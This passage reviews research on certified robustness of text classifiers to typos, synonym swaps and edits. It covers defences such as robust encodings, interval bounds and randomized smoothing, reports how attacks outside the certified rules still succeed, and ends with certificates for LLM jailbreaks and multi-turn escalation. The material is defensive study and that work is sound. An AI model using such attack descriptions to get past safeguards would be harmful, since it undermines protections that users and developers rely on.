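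Pruthi and colleagues designed their corrector for one or two typos per text, not for one in every word. But RobEn also does better on SST-2 when the corrector has to handle only one typo, scoring 80.7% against 75%. Part of that difference may come from the underlying BERT models. The one in the RobEn experiments had a standard accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 90.3% for the one in the earlier paper, which was trained on fewer examples.

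Averaged over six tasks, RobEn's standard accuracy is about ten points lower than plain BERT's, so a developer who expects no attacks would do better with BERT. If attackers alter more than about 14% of incoming texts, RobEn makes fewer errors overall.

The column of most common labels provides another comparison, because a program that always gives the most common label has a robust accuracy equal to that label's share of the examples. The shares for five of the tasks come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), a thesis that lists them for GLUE's development sets. They are approximate for SST-2 and MRPC because Jones and colleagues used the test sets for those tasks. The benchmark's own paper, *GLUE* (2018), gives nearly the same shares for MRPC and QQP. MNLI's three labels are roughly equally common.

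Under attack, the typo corrector does worse than this trivial program on every task except SST-2, so beating the corrector is not a demanding test. RobEn beats the trivial program by about 30 points on SST-2 and MNLI, 21 on QNLI, 18 on QQP and 12 on MRPC. On RTE it scores three points lower, so a user who cared only about robust accuracy would do better with the trivial program, which ignores the text. With connected components, even RobEn's standard accuracy on RTE, 52.7%, is no higher than the share of examples with the most common label.

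### Scrambled letters

Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who can rearrange the inner letters of each word in any order, for example turning "perturbation" into "peabreuottin". The beam search, which keeps the five most promising versions at each step, reduced BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With an encoding for this attack, robust accuracy was 81.4%.

Standard accuracy was also 81.4%, because rearranging a word's interior letters cannot change its code. The code depends only on the first letter, the last letter and an alphabetical list of the letters in between, so this holds even for unknown words. Two words share a code only if one is a rearrangement of the other, as with "form" and "from". Chains like the one from "at" to "about" cannot arise, so the encoding loses much less information. On RTE, robust accuracy rises to 61.4%, well above the share of examples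 with the most common label.

### Would the same idea work for synonyms?

Synonyms do form chains, as Jia and colleagues found in 2019 when they considered making a model treat all neighbouring words alike. They put any two words connected by a chain of permitted swaps into the same class, which is the connected-component construction applied to synonyms. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier could do little with such a code, so they rejected the idea.

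A year later, Jones and colleagues wrote that their framework "extends easily" to replacing words with synonyms, but they reported no experiment testing this. Jia's thesis, completed the same summer, does not repeat the claim in its discussion of robust encodings.

Agglomerative clustering could cut the chain between "good" and "bad", but this would reduce stability more than it does with typos. A typo such as "aet" is usually not a word, so the encoding can assign it to "at", and only the rare word "abet" loses stability. A synonym, however, is a word with its own code. If two neighbours fall into different clusters, an attacker can change the code by swapping one for the other, and if each is on the other's list, both lose stability. Common words also have common synonyms, so the cuts cannot always be limited to rare words.

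The number of encodings could then grow quickly. Fourteen words with two possible codes each give 16,384 combinations, which exceeds the cutoff of 10,000, and an IMDB review can have hundreds of words. The framework still applies in principle, but the exact calculation may become impractical.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, built an encoder that cuts these chains. It goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code, the encoder gives it the code of its closest coded synonym, or makes the word itself a new code if it has no coded synonym. The encoder then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. A chain splits into two codes if the encoder reaches both ends before the middle, but all its words may receive the same code if the encoder works along it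 from one end. Going by frequency gave better protection than a random order.

On IMDB, BERT had a standard accuracy of 89.5% with this encoder and 92.3% without it, so the encoder kept enough information to judge sentiment. With the encoder, BERT scored 89.3% under each of three synonym attacks. A CNN with the encoder fell from 86.8% to 66.4% under its most damaging attack, while a CNN with IBP training fell from 78.6% to 71.5% under its own. The encoder's CNN could change its answers only if the codes changed, so some swaps must have replaced a word with one from a different cluster.

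Wang and colleagues measured these scores by attacking 200 texts per dataset for each model. They did not count the possible encodings of each text or calculate exact robust accuracy, so BERT's 89.3% is an upper limit on its robustness to synonyms.

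## How the two guarantees were extended, tested and criticised

### Why interval bounds fail on deep networks

The 2019 method certified shallow networks, although deep models such as BERT already classified text more accurately. The method is hard to extend to deep models because interval arithmetic gives every number its own range and ignores how the numbers depend on one another, and the resulting error compounds from layer to layer.

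In a made-up network, each layer takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y and x − y. If x and y start between −1 and 1, the first layer's outputs both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer adds those outputs, and interval arithmetic puts the sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the calculated one. After twelve layers, the depth of the standard BERT model, the calculated range is 64 times as wide as the true one.

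Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) applied the 2019 method to BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. Their results table lists the method's certified accuracy as "N.A." because the bounds became too loose to use.

### Voting over random copies

The main answer to this problem was randomized smoothing, which image researchers had developed. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer, without needing to know how the network works inside. A small change to the input is unlikely to overturn a strong majority, and a theorem gives how large the majority must be to guarantee that it can't.

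*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted the idea to word swaps. It gives each word a pool of up to 100 related words and makes each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random draw from its pool. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the replacement for that word is drawn from the synonym's pool instead. The two pools overlap, so many copies could have come from either the original text or the altered one.

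Let oᵢ be the share of word i's pool that also belongs to its synonym's pool, taking the synonym with the smallest overlap. If the attacker may swap every word, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

q = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_L)

The attacker can therefore take at most q from the correct label and add at most q to the runner-up. If the correct label leads by more than 2q, it wins the vote on every permitted version. When the overlaps multiply to 0.9, for example, a lead of more than 20 percentage points is enough. In long texts, the overlaps must be almost complete, because fifty words with an overlap of 0.99 each give a product of about 0.6, and the required lead rises to 79 points.

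SAFER builds its pools from chains of synonyms. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, they all share one pool, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. The shared pool is a random version of the shared codes in the 2020 paper. In longer chains, like the one that joins "good" to "bad", each word's pool holds only the 100 words most similar to it. With this limit, a CNN on IMDB had 88.1% standard accuracy and 81.2% certified accuracy. With a limit of 20, certified accuracy fell to 65.6% because the pools overlapped less. With a limit of 1,000, the copies lost so much of the original meaning that even standard accuracy fell to 67.5%.

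Because the method needs only a model's outputs, it works with BERT and with models that read single characters or pieces of words. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) presents this flexibility as the method's advance over interval bounds.

The guarantee is weaker in one respect. There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the program estimates the vote from a sample, which could be unrepresentative. Zhao and colleagues set the confidence at 99.9% for each text, so a text without a robust majority has at most a one in a thousand chance of being falsely certified. The 2019 interval proof and the 2020 method, which runs the classifier on every possible encoding, do not have this risk.

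Smoothing also requires more computation. The guarantee covers the vote, not the underlying network, so a site that relies on it must classify many copies of each incoming message. Zhao and colleagues used 30,000 random samples to certify a single text, whereas the 2019 CNN certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds.

### Comparing certified accuracy on IMDB

Certified accuracies are comparable only if the attacker is allowed the same word swaps. Ye and colleagues compiled their own synonym lists, while Zhao and colleagues, whose method is called CISS, used the 2019 lists without the language-model filter. The table gives certified accuracy on IMDB in per cent.

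| Method and model | SAFER's lists | 2019 lists, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, CNN | 79.74 | 68.60 |
| SAFER, CNN | 81.16 | not tested |
| SAFER, BERT | 87.35 | 69.20 |
| CISS, BERT | not tested | 76.45 |

The IBP score of 68.60% is lower than the 74.2% in the 2019 paper, probably in large part because removing the filter gives the attacker more swaps.

On SAFER's own lists, SAFER with BERT beat the 2019 method by almost eight points. On the 2019 lists, its lead was only 0.6 points, even though BERT is a much stronger model than a shallow CNN. On Yelp reviews, the CNN with IBP did better, at 83.81% against 80.63%. Zhao and colleagues blame SAFER's pools, which connect many unrelated words. In their tests, SAFER added some robustness but lowered standard accuracy from 96% to 82%.

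CISS keeps interval bounds but uses them only where they are tight. A shallow CNN, built with the 2019 method, turns the text into a list of numbers, and IBP limits how far any combination of swaps can move that list. BERT then classifies copies of the list with random noise added, and the text is certified if the majority for one label is large enough to withstand a move of that size. A strong attack reduced accuracy on IMDB to 78.29% for CISS, less than two points above its certified accuracy, and to 5.68% for ordinary BERT.

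These results from 2020 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest because later work studies larger models and less restricted attackers.

### Inserted and deleted words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues at the University of Melbourne point out in *CERT-ED* (2024) that inserting a single word voids any certificate for word swaps. Interval bound propagation is hard to extend to insertions and deletions because it assumes an input of fixed length, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025).

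CERT-ED makes its random copies by deleting words. Suppose it deletes each word with a probability of 90%. If an attacker has replaced r words, the chance that all of them disappear from a copy is 0.9^r, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The correct label therefore keeps its majority if its lead is greater than

2 × (1 − 0.9^r)

The same formula covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. Certifying two edits requires a lead of more than 38 points, and certifying six requires about 94. Seven would require more than 100, so no text can be certified against seven edits at this deletion rate.

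An average IMDB review has 231 words, of which about 23 remain after the deletions. Even so, the vote classified 88.26% of reviews correctly, compared with 93.47% for the same type of model without smoothing. For the median review, the certificate covered any two edits. Results were better for spam, where standard accuracy fell by only 0.2 points and the median certificate covered six edits.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. On IMDB, one version had a standard accuracy of 87.99% and certified 2.86 edits on average. A version that deleted more words had a lower standard accuracy, 85.25%, but certified 4.26 edits on average.

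AdaptDel and the 2019 method protect against very different attackers. The 2019 certificate allows every word to be changed, but only to words on a short list, while AdaptDel allows any word to be used, but only in a few places. With the more aggressive version of AdaptDel, the median certificate covers at least 10^20 texts, while the median review in the 2019 paper has 10^31 permitted versions. Neither set of texts contains the other, so comparing their sizes does not show which guarantee is more useful.

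Allowing any word also allows changes that reverse the meaning. One insertion turns "a good film" into "not a good film", and a classifier certified robust to one edit must give both the same label. The 2019 lists are meant to exclude such changes. The Melbourne researchers acknowledge that the number of edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, certifies robustness to character insertions and deletions without sampling. It calculates a limit G on how much one character edit can change the classifier's lead, which is the score of the correct label minus the next highest score. Dividing the lead by G and rounding down gives the number of edits the classifier is guaranteed to withstand. This takes a single run of the network.

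LipsLev's guarantees are modest. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two, with a network whose standard accuracy was 74.80%. Testing every possible single edit showed that the network classified 62.07% of texts correctly whatever the edit, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. On IMDB, a version of IBP adapted to insertions certified 61.50% of reviews against one edit, compared with 31.37% for LipsLev. But IBP needed 138 seconds per review, slightly longer than testing every edit, while LipsLev needed about 0.005 seconds. LipsLev applies only to convolutional networks, not to Transformers, the family that includes BERT and today's large language models.

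### Certificates for large language models

Smoothing also lets researchers certify a commercial language model without access to its internals. In CluCERT, Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, by then an outdated model. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The program then makes 1,000 copies with random synonym swaps, discards those whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote among GPT-3.5's answers for the rest.

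At a confidence level of 95%, the certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 film reviews, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. These numbers apply to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, and the certificate does not account for the possibility that an edit might change which words are kept in the shortened text. When Wang and colleagues attacked a smaller open model with this defence, one attack still succeeded on 41.3% of the SST-2 reviews.

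Researchers have also adapted smoothing to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) contains a theorem that again ties the number of tolerable changes to the size of the majority. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) traces this line of work back to SAFER and notes that the earlier certificates cover only a single prompt. Attackers often start a conversation with harmless requests and then escalate, and the paper aims to extend certificates to such conversations.

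*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. It covers ordinary variation in wording and format, not worst-case changes chosen by an attacker. Its certificates allow a stated proportion of the altered versions to fail, whereas a single failure would rule out a certificate under the 2019 definition. The paper still describes its guarantees as conservative.

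### Typos that the 2020 rules exclude

Jones and colleagues proved their result for an attacker who makes at most one typo per word and leaves the first and last letters unchanged. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested attacks that break such rules. Against a classifier with robust encodings, attacks that followed the rules succeeded 0.96% of the time, but relaxing one rule could raise the success rate to 98.09%.

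This test doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only typos in the perturbation set. The result is instead a reason to doubt the choice of set. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues call the rules "unrealistic", noting that they forbid the attacker to add or delete a space, although earlier published attacks do this. The limit is there to make a proof possible, and a spammer has no reason to follow it.

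Besides having a basis in reading research, the rule about first and last letters excludes many changes that produce a different word, such as "cat" to "hat". It also keeps the encoding informative. Without it, "cat", "hat" and "hot" would form a chain, and far more of the vocabulary would have to share codes.

But evidence that readers cope with jumbled inner letters does not show that they fail when an outer letter changes. Most people would recognise "terribl" as "terrible". The rule therefore leaves out many meaning-preserving typos that an attacker can also use.

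Robustness is much harder without the restrictions. In the LipsLev experiments, a small convolutional network reached 48.78% robust accuracy on SST-2 when the attacker could make any single character edit in the whole text. BERT with robust encodings reached 80.7% on the same task with a typo allowed in every word, but only typos that followed the 2020 rules. The two models differ in many ways, so the rules account for only part of the gap.

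Changes outside the set do not always do so much damage. Zhao and colleagues altered IMDB reviews by adding, replacing and deleting words, then measured certified accuracy against word swaps. The 2019 method scored 67.1%, compared with 68.6% on the original reviews. But these edits seem to have been largely random, and a targeted change can do far more. In a different task, answering questions about a passage, Jia added sentences designed to mislead the models. Such sentences fall outside any list of word swaps or typos, and they cut the average score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%.

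### Swaps that spoil the text

A perturbation set may also include changes it should leave out. In an example from the appendix of the 2019 paper, the permitted swaps turn "incredible how the did it" into "unthinkable how the am it". The new phrase is ungrammatical and no longer makes it clear that the writer was impressed.

The most direct human evidence comes from a test by Alzantot and colleagues, in which volunteers mostly agreed with the original labels of altered reviews. But at most a fifth of the words in each review had been changed, so the volunteers did not judge the most heavily altered texts that a 2019 certificate covers.

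Later findings about word-level attacks are less favourable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. Dyrmishi and co-authors concluded that people do notice leading attacks of this kind in practice, and Hou and co-authors reported that 56.5% of their own attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Those attacks choose replacements in other ways, so the figure is not an estimate for the 2019 lists, but it does show that similarity between word vectors is a poor substitute for asking readers whether the meaning has changed.

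A swap that produces nonsense is less serious than one that reverses the correct label, but the classifier still has to learn to label the nonsense consistently. This may be one reason robust training lowered the CNN's accuracy on ordinary reviews.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to character edits because they are less likely to change the meaning. They report that such attacks had lost relevance because defences like robust encodings and Pruthi and colleagues' typo corrector seemed so strong.

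### Later use and Raghunathan's later work

The 2019 paper also introduced a faster version of the genetic search attack, which became a standard recipe in TextAttack, a software library that researchers use to test language models.

Raghunathan has since worked on a broader range of failures. In *Beyond Adversaries*, a 2023 keynote at a workshop on adversarial machine learning, Raghunathan discussed systems that fail because real-world data differ from their training data. A threat model, a formal description of what an attacker may do, can sometimes capture the difference, but in many cases, according to the abstract, "there is no convenient threat model" that does. The talk covered ways to measure and improve robustness without one, including using large models trained on broad data.

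The following year, Raghunathan and co-authors published a paper on the "Purple Problem", which separates defining what counts as bad language model output from enforcing that definition.

In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated interview for a Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme, Raghunathan still gives typos as an example of why robustness matters, because they can often let toxic content pass as non-toxic. She calls robustness "a very particular aspect of reliability"; reliability also includes factual accuracy and not amplifying biases. At the time, her group was studying how to fine-tune large models for particular tasks without losing abilities they already had. Neither the interview nor the keynote abstract covers certified defences, so the change of subject is not evidence that she has changed her mind about them.
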